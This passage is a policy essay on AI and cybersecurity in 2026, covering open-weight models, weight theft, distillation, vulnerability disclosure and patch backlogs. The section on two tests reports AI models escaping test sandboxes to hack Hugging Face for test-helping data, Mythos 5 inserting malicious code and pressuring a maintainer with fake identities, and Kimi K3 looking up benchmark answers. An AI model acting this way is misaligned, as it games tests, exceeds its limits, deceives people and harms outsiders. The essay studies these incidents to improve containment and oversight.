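Saxe argues for American open models to keep democracies from depending on Chinese ones. American developers have largely stopped releasing open models, and Saxe asks readers to imagine a world in which models under Beijing's indirect control do 80% of the AI work in democracies, including running commands on companies' servers. Saxe considers that a much greater danger than the help attackers would get from stronger American open models. Saxe also thinks that stopping the spread would take more cooperation between the United States and China than is attainable.

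The usual objection to Saxe's plan is that its safeguards work only for closed models. Once a model's parameters are public, users can train it to stop refusing, and nobody monitors what they do with it. Saxe accepts this, and even says that attackers can retrain open models to be more useful to them than closed ones. The two halves of the proposal therefore need to be judged separately.

The half of the argument about closed models is persuasive for skills that open models already have. It is weaker for new skills, because it relies on defenders adopting them faster than attackers do, and many defenders can't. A hospital that needs four months to install a patch gains little from access to the model that found the flaw. Saxe is also confident that attackers will avoid monitored services, but that depends on how good the monitoring is.

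Dependence on Chinese models is a serious worry, but American companies could address it without publishing the models that are best at hacking. A company could publish a model about as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attackers can already download, and compete on price, reliability and other capabilities. Organisations that want to run their own model would then have an alternative to a Chinese one, and attackers would gain little.

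### Theft and imitation

A thief who copies a closed model's parameters can use it as freely as someone who downloads an open model, without waiting for an open equivalent. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so other attackers would still have to wait, but if the theft happened on the day of release, the state's targets would lose their whole head start.

Weight security means making such theft slow, difficult and easy to notice. A developer can keep the parameters encrypted except while the model is running, store them on few machines, limit which staff can reach them, and require two people to approve any copy. It can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. A model of 3 trillion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy it in 40 minutes. If the machines can send out only one megabyte a second,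 the same copy takes 35 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. This limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the model onto a portable drive, so the developer needs physical controls too.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that in July the company's own models got into its research systems without human direction before they reached Hugging Face. An outside attacker with a comparable model might do the same. Governments could make strong weight security a condition of contracts or of a licence, and test it by hiring people to attempt a theft. Of all the measures against spread, weight security protects the most time, up to the full four to seven months against a thief, but only if it stops every attempt.

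Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Developers can respond by limiting each account's queries, looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, and showing only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Limiting requests per account achieves little by itself. If each account may make 1,000 requests a day, a company that wants 10 million answers needs 100 days with 100 accounts, but only one day with 10,000. Limits work only if new accounts are hard to open, which requires identity checks. Limits also inconvenience defenders, who send many requests when they scan large programs for flaws. Developers can give higher limits to defenders they have already vetted.

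On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers everywhere use it, and it isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way.

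In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the more specific accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports his claim and suggests that such training could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the top American models. That would make sense if Fable's safeguards left few hacking answers to copy. But the US export order kept Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July, so Moonshot would have had only a few weeks with it before launching K3. Moonshot says its later gains in hacking came from more training of its own.

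Limiting distillation could realistically give defenders a few extra weeks. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. AISI's estimate of the lag fell by two or three months between 2025 and July 2026. Defenders might regain those months if distillation caused all of that change and developers could stop it completely, but developers can't. The gain could be larger if Chinese companies were already relying heavily on distillation in 2025.

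### Two tests that reached real targets

Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when two of them, one still unreleased, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that they were trying to steal information that would help them do well on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

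The damage was limited, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that OpenAI's models had altered its public models or datasets, though it had to rebuild some of its machines. But no outside defender could have used the capability it faced to prepare for the attack. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

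The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident days later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

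AISI stresses that no model escaped. Its staff had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet and switched off the developers' screening to see what the models could do at their best. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the permitted limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* likewise attributes its incident to models that resorted to improper strategies when tasks were hard. Testers need hard tasks to measure the strongest models, so they can't avoid the problem by choosing easier ones.

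### Rules for testing dangerous models

These incidents suggest, first, that hacking tests should run on isolated networks. Testers can install the tools a model needs before a test starts, and open outside connections only to named addresses and for a stated reason. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case. Isolation makes tests somewhat less realistic, and OpenAI says its tighter security will slow its research. It is reasonable to accept these drawbacks because the outsiders at risk never agreed to take part.

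Telling a model to stay within limits is a useful addition to containment but a poor substitute for it. In OpenAI's later tests, safety instructions stopped GPT-6 Cyber from attacking forbidden services. But when AISI replayed its own incident, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

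Isolation can also fail, so someone has to watch the test as it runs. AISI's security team stopped everything within an hour of noticing the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now building monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen. OpenAI's missed warnings suggest that a named person, preferably outside the team that wants the results, should also have the authority and duty to halt a test at the first sign that a model has gone beyond its limits.

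Incident reporting would help victims learn sooner what they are facing. A workable rule might require a developer to tell the affected organisation within a day of discovering that its model caused the incident, and a national authority within three days. OpenAI now voluntarily keeps a public page on such incidents, and AISI chose to alert GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its own account.

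Other developers and testers may not act on a published incident. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and AISI's began four days later, in an exercise with open internet access. An authority that receives a serious report should therefore be able to tell other developers and testers to pause similar tests until they have checked their own set-ups. Chinese developers need the same warnings, since Constantin reports that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online.

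If these precautions fail, ordinary negligence rules require a victim seeking compensation to show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. Lawmakers could instead make anyone who tests offensive capabilities pay for any damage the test causes to outsiders, even if they were not careless. The tester chose to take the risk and is best placed to reduce it. Many legal systems already have a similar rule for blasting with explosives.

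The main objection is that strict liability could discourage testing, especially by universities and small independent groups, or encourage developers to hide incidents. Lawmakers could limit the rule to harm to outsiders who had not agreed to the test, and governments could insure public-interest testers. Developers that hide incidents should face heavier penalties than those that report them promptly.

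Two members of the US Congress responded to the Hugging Face incident with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. This would help stop a test that had gone wrong, but it would not compensate the victim.

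## Getting discovered software flaws fixed

A head start helps only if somebody fixes the flaws that defenders find, and in 2026 fixing fell far behind finding. Anthropic's search of open-source software provides the best public record of this, because the company publishes a count for nearly every stage. (The flaws that Glasswing members found and fixed in their own products are not in these counts.)

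### From candidate to installed patch

The figures below are as of 2 November and come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software.

| Stage | Who does the work | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Six outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | The same firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainer | The firms (1,862) and Anthropic directly (3,225) | 5,087, in 680 projects |
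| Acknowledged | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | Maintainers | 629 |
| Installed | Users, and companies that build the software into products | Unknown |

The outside firms try to reproduce each suspected flaw, decide whether it is real and how serious, and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed about a sixth of the suspected flaws. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of the whole process, and that it has lacked the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws.

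Anthropic also sends some reports straight to maintainers without outside review, often because the maintainers have asked for everything at once. In May, Anthropic reported that it had sent 1,129 of these. Such direct reports account for about three-fifths of the increase in reports since then.

By November, maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports and released patches for 12%. A released patch may still take a long time to reach users, because a library can be part of many other products, and the maker of each product has to ship the new version.

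*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, the number of candidate flaws grew by about 91 a day, reports by 21 and patches by 3. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if they received no more reports. This forecast is too pessimistic, because many reports turn out not to need a security fix.

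In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because by November every report from May was well past 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still lack a patch, though some of these may have been duplicates or not worth fixing.

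Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. By then they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average could be calculated only from those 75, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 455 would take.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic 629

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, and reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

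VulnCheck took its number from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of 7,349 findings. Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding, a code computed from its details, so that anyone can later check that the company hasn't altered them. The ledger marks 217 findings as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats these 217 as part of the 629 that the dashboard counts as patched.

Publication delay could explain some of the gap, because Anthropic has been waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, and the 45 days for those had passed by November. At least 200 patches therefore seem to be missing from the ledger for some other reason.

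The larger number is the better estimate. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes it counts, although a CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists. According to the dashboard, maintainers released about 208 patches between early September and November, not 15. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because more than 30,000 of them have never reached maintainers. That percentage mostly reflects how slowly people can review the candidates.

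VulnCheck also points to 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September, and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck sees the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Withdrawn findings include those that repeat an issue somebody else already knew about, retractions, and some entries that Anthropic has edited.

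The duplicates therefore mainly show poor sorting, which wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic says it had already reported many of them, and most were probably among the reports that no outside firm had reviewed. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In November, after removing duplicates, it counted 3,225. If duplicates explain the drop, about a third of the unreviewed reports described a flaw that Anthropic had already found. In that case, maintainers may have received closer to 31 reports a day than 21.

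VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but successful early patching would also keep that number low.

### What curl did with 45 reports

The data-transfer tool curl runs on billions of devices. In late October its maintainers joined OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects on request. On 5 November they received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. According to an early count cited by VulnCheck, the maintainers had published 34 of the reports. They had decided that 19 of these did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

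Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers ultimately confirmed five low-severity vulnerabilities. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, three described no bug, and one mistakenly described a vulnerability that its suggested fix would have created.

Of the 45 reports on curl, 41 (91%) identified a real fault, close to the 94.2% that the outside firms judged valid across all projects. But only 11% described what curl's maintainers considered a vulnerability. The firms' figure mostly measures whether a fault exists, and it includes duplicates and faults that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Other projects might well confirm a larger share of reports, because curl's code is heavily audited and its maintainers recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

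Maintainers can't safely ignore the scanner, though. It also found a curl flaw that they rated high severity, because a malicious server could have used it to run code on a user's computer.

Curl changed its rules because of the number of reports arriving from all sources. Since 26 October, Cornelißen writes, it has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made publicly. This lets more people help assess and fix the flaws, but attackers can read the reports too. Stenberg says curl may reconsider its place in Anthropic's programme if the findings stay this trivial.

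### Patches, money and time

Anthropic already sends a patch with each report where its tools can produce one, which seems an obvious remedy. At curl, a few patches were almost exactly what the maintainers needed, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 faults were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

A patch saves more time if it comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and with proof that the project's existing tests still pass. But if a model is wrong about what the program is supposed to do, as one was with curl's backwards report, its test will contain the same mistake, so someone who knows the program still has to check the patch.

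The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. SecurityWeek adds that the credits go to organisations that help maintainers, and that Anthropic had earlier given $4 million. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but experienced people's time is scarcer. If each of the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws took ten hours of work at $100 an hour, fixing them all would cost about $4.5 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but finding the people would be harder, since a volunteer with a full-time job can't suddenly free up 20 hours a week and a newcomer may need months to learn the code. Paying maintainers through long-term contracts would therefore help more than one-off grants.

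Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks in May, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how serious the companies' flaws were or how many companies took part.

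Opt-in scanning lets a project choose whether to receive findings, which is fairer than sending it hundreds of unexpected reports. But it also shifts the work of checking findings from paid firms to the maintainers. A neglected project may have nobody to apply for scanning, though its users may need the help most.

Limits on reporting rates keep maintainers from being swamped. By May some had asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company now tries to agree on a pace before it sends a project many reports. But while a report waits, someone else may find the same flaw, and that could just as easily be an attacker as a defender. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE had found and helped to fix first.

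A limit does less harm if the most serious reports go first, but Claude's severity ratings are a poor way to identify them. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. If a project received 40 reports and could handle ten a month, Claude would mark about 37 as serious at those rates and the maintainers about 21, so Claude's ratings would hardly help them choose the first ten.

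Paying people who know the code is the most effective of these remedies, because they are needed both to review candidate flaws and to write fixes. Tested patches save them time. Opt-in scanning and rate limits mainly change who has to wait, but they are worth having until more people are available.

### The US clearinghouse

A limit agreed with Anthropic doesn't bind anyone else. After Mythos Preview found one flaw in curl in May, other people joined the search. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one release then fixed 18 flaws, a record for the project. A central body could stop several teams from scanning the same code and reporting the same flaws.

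The US executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a vulnerability clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. According to the text quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, the clearinghouse must coordinate scanning so that teams don't interfere with each other, find and validate vulnerabilities, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

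The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It was "already operative", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported that officials said it was receiving reports and setting priorities for patching. It uses VINCE, the system CISA already uses to coordinate vulnerability reports (GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

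Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or how the clearinghouse would work with CISA's other programmes. In August, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

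By early December the government did not appear to have published any results from Gold Eagle. Nobody outside the government can tell how many flaws it has validated, how many duplicates it has caught, or whether maintainers patch faster because of it. The government could publish figures on all three every month without revealing any flaws.

Even if it works well, a clearinghouse mainly sorts reports. It doesn't add people who can write fixes unless it also pays them. It gathers unpatched flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target for spies, and people who find flaws may worry that the NSA will keep some for its own operations.

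### Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30

Deadlines press software makers to fix flaws they might otherwise leave indefinitely. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

| | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
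| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows maintainers another 14 days if they are making progress and ask for it. Anthropic will negotiate separate schedules for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, are exempt. For serious flaws already past the old deadline, Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days before it starts publishing in January.

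Anthropic argues that the 90-day limit rested on two assumptions that no longer hold. The first was that people need a long time to write fixes, but models can now help. The second was that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic says it sees flaws being rediscovered more often as models improve, though it gives no rate. If attackers probably have the flaw already, secrecy mostly keeps users from protecting themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

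If Anthropic publishes a flaw before a patch exists, attackers who would never have found it can use it, and many users have no way to protect themselves. A tight deadline may also push a tired volunteer into releasing a bad patch.

Which effect is larger depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws and how many maintainers can meet the deadline. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers have the same chance each month of finding any one of them. Maintainers patch all 100 on day 90 under the old limit, while under the new one they patch some on day 30 and Anthropic publishes the rest.

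| Chance per month that attackers find a given flaw | Flaws attackers get under the 90-day limit | Share maintainers must patch by day 30 for the new limit to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | More than 81% |
| 30% | 66 | More than 49% |
| 50% | 88 | More than 25% |

If the chance is 10%, for example, attackers find 10 of the flaws in the first month. If maintainers patch 81% of the other 90, Anthropic publishes the remaining 17, and attackers again have 27. The example makes the old limit look better than it is by assuming that everyone meets it, which maintainers plainly haven't done. But it also counts a flaw known to one attacker the same as one published to the whole world.

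Curl fixed 30 of its 41 flaws within weeks. That rate would justify the shorter deadline in the lower two rows of the table but not in the first. Few open-source projects are as well staffed, and by November maintainers overall had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Unless they fix serious flaws much faster than that, a strict 30-day deadline would help attackers more than it hinders them in every row. Longer extensions for understaffed projects would reduce this risk.

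When no patch exists, Anthropic could also publish only a warning and a workaround, and withhold the working exploit. That would slow less skilled attackers, but a capable model may be able to find the flaw from a short description. Getting a patch written before the deadline would be safer. When a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days and Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator, the coordinator could pay a developer to write and test a fix in the remaining 15 days. If the project still doesn't release the fix, the coordinator could offer it to the companies that distribute the software.

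## Raising security where defenders are weakest

Even when a software maker releases a patch on time, many organisations are slow to install it. According to UK government figures from 2025, cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

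### Why patched flaws stay open

Hospitals often own scanners and laboratory machines that outlast the software inside them. They can't update that software on their own, because the manufacturer has to confirm that the machine will still work safely. A water utility may never have a quiet hour to restart the computer that controls its pumps. Schools and small firms more often lack staff. One technician may look after several sites, and may not know which programs contain a vulnerable library.

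The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the damage such delays can do. It encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. In England it affected at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The UK's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

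Well-funded organisations can still have weak security. The credit-reporting company Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. When a serious flaw in the web software Apache Struts became public in March 2017, its staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, stole records on about 148 million Americans, and went unnoticed for 76 days. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its equipment, but it had done neither.

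### The trailing-edge argument

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations like these "trailing-edge". They rely on old software, understaff their security teams and patch slowly. Until now this has often been a tolerable risk, because vulnerable organisations far outnumbered skilled attackers, who picked the most profitable targets.

AI can make small firms worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of extorting $20,000 from a small firm, so an attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If the attempt takes a week of a skilled person's time, at $5,000, the attacker would expect to lose money. In AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Even if choosing a victim and collecting the ransom brought the total to $1,000, the attack would now be profitable on average, though the firm's security hadn't changed.

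Fear of arrest may also deter fewer people, since AI can remove some of the clues that identify attackers. Attackers can turn a patch into an exploit sooner, so trailing-edge organisations can't catch up just by copying what the best defenders do today. A policy of patching within two weeks, which most British businesses didn't have in 2025, may already be too slow for internet-facing systems.

The paper predicted a dramatic rise in attacks in the near future, but by autumn 2026 nobody had clearly measured one. Attackers may still be short of people who can negotiate ransoms and launder the money. They may also be holding back to avoid provoking governments. The paper argues that this restraint probably wouldn't last, because cheap attacks bring in more attackers, and attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American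 fuel supplier, later said it hadn't meant to cause wide disruption.

The economic mechanism is convincing, but its timing is uncertain. Waiting for proof would be risky, because companies tend to raise their security spending only after an attack, and patients and customers bear much of the damage. This is the main reason for governments to step in.

### Who pays, and how soon it helps

| Instrument | Who pays first | How soon it can help |
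|---|---|---|
| Binding patch deadlines | The organisation that runs the system | Weeks, if it has the staff |
| Minimum rules for essential services | Operators, then their customers or taxpayers | Two years or more |
| Liability for software makers | Makers, then buyers through higher prices | Years, because courts have to decide cases |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers that sell in the EU | Reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 |
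| Memory-safe languages | Makers, or whoever funds the rewriting | Immediately for new code, years for old code |
| Shared security services | Governments, or members who pool their money | Months |
| Subsidised AI tools | Governments or AI companies | Weeks to grant access, longer to use it well |

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, so new laws will mostly come too late for the current generation of models. Deadlines, shared services and subsidies can help sooner, but they don't stop manufacturers from selling insecure products.

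### Patch deadlines and minimum rules

In November 2021 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix any flaw in its catalogue of flaws that attackers use, normally within two weeks for recent ones. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed these flaws nine days sooner on average than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on systems facing the internet. The order doesn't bind hospitals, utilities or state governments. The UK government requires some of its suppliers to hold the Cyber Essentials certificate, which sets a 14-day limit for fixing serious flaws.

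Fast patching can interrupt a service. Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. An organisation can limit this danger by installing a patch on a few machines first, waiting a day, and keeping a way to undo it. A sensible patching deadline would let an organisation disconnect or isolate a machine that it can't patch in time, provided that a named manager approves the exception and it expires on a set date. Without that option, a deadline would push hospitals either to break the rule or to risk disrupting equipment that patients need.

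Minimum rules cover more than patching. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires larger organisations in fields such as energy, water and health to manage cyber risks and give an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. The most important organisations face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many EU countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law. The directive also generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff, which include many of those with the weakest security.

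Britain has had similar rules for essential services since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends them to data centres and to managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT. This could help small firms indirectly, since many leave their security to such a provider.

The United States regulates cybersecurity sector by sector, which has been hard to do for water. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of public water systems. Several states and two water associations sued, a court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October.

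A regulator can check compliance with such rules by scanning the internet-facing systems of every utility it oversees and counting how many still have a known flaw 14 days after the patch is released. Relying on documents instead can reward paperwork, which is a common complaint about such rules. Equifax had a patching policy, audits and due dates for fixing the faults the audits found, but it still left a server unpatched. Scans miss machines inside the network, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites and compare the equipment list with what is there. A fine may also take money from a small utility that needs it for repairs, which is a reason to offer help before a penalty.

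### Making software makers responsible

A hospital can't rewrite the software it buys, so the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. From 11 December 2027, they may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws, and must provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and give a fuller account within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

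The act will do little for equipment already in use. Products that go on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the update duty unless their makers substantially change them, and medical devices fall under separate EU rules. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but it also leaves out older equipment, such as a scanner bought in 2015.

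Liability would let victims claim compensation from the maker. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for harm caused by a defect, including a failure to supply security updates, even if the victim can't prove negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, so a patient injured when a hospital's systems failed might have a case, while the hospital could not recover its own losses. The Biden administration proposed a broader shift of liability to software makers in 2023, but didn't get one through Congress.

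A badly drafted law could burden volunteers who write open-source software, as critics fear, and an unpaid maintainer facing lawsuits might stop. The two EU laws largely avoid this. Both exempt open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and a company that builds it into a product is responsible for the whole product. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires that company to report any flaw it finds to the maintainer and to share its fix if it has written one. This could slowly reduce the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws, because companies that profit from the code would have to do some of the repairs.

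Makers can also write new software in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Languages such as C and C++ let a faulty program read or write parts of memory it should never touch, and memory-safe languages automatically prevent most of these errors. Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. This worked because flaws are concentrated in recent code.

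The cheapest first step is to write new code in a safe programming language. Mythos Preview found flaws in code more than twenty years old, which is a reason to rewrite some old code too, starting with the parts that process files or network traffic from untrusted sources. AI can do much of the translation, but a translated program may behave slightly differently from the original, and a factory or hospital may depend on the original's exact behaviour. Rewriting also doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen password.

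### Shared services

A hundred small water utilities can share a round-the-clock security team that none of them could hire alone. In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) sends warnings to thousands of public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities, and helps them with incidents. It moved to paid membership after its federal funding ended in September 2025, and the organisations with the smallest budgets are least able to afford the fees.

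Private managed providers are the other route. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, schools and utilities partly through such companies. But an attacker who breaks into a provider may reach all its customers at once. In 2021, criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya's management software and reached up to 1,500 businesses through fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers. Providers should therefore meet stricter rules than the organisations they serve and keep each customer's systems separate.

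### OpenAI's $1 billion

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its vetted access scheme, for defenders with few resources. It aimed for them to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. The programme prioritises water and electricity operators, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It includes training, technical support and a pilot with MS-ISAC for public bodies and water systems. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in free credits and other help after attacks on American water systems. It says teams used that help to write and confirm fixes while water service continued.

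Very little is known about uptake. OpenAI said at the launch that 2,000 organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but these had joined before the subsidy and included security companies and police forces. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion defenders had used. It is also unclear how much of the subsidy is meant for Americans. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids and water systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI pledged "over $1 billion" in subsidised usage alongside an agreement with Ukraine later that month. OpenAI had already said it would extend the subsidy to partner countries, so this may be the same money.

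If 10,000 organisations shared $1 billion equally, each would have $100,000 to spend in six months. At $168 a run, that would pay for almost 600 attacks like the one on AISI's simulated network. A utility with one IT employee could not work through the results. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* finds that many infrastructure defenders also lack the incentives or trust to use AI for defence. The training and the MS-ISAC pilot may therefore matter more than the credits. Credits spent would also be a poor measure of success, so OpenAI should report how many fixes the recipients installed. A randomised rollout could show how many of those fixes they would have installed anyway.

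AI tools also bring risks. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares the present rush to adopt them to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to attacks they are still struggling with. A model that fails at a bank may raise a false fraud alert, but one that fails in a water utility's control system could cut off the water, and there may be fewer staff left who can take over. It makes sense to let AI review a utility's code and test its patches long before letting it operate the pumps. Utilities also need a way to keep working when their computers fail, as Ukraine's railway did when it kept trains running after Russian hackers attacked it in 2025.

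### A seller's advice to governments

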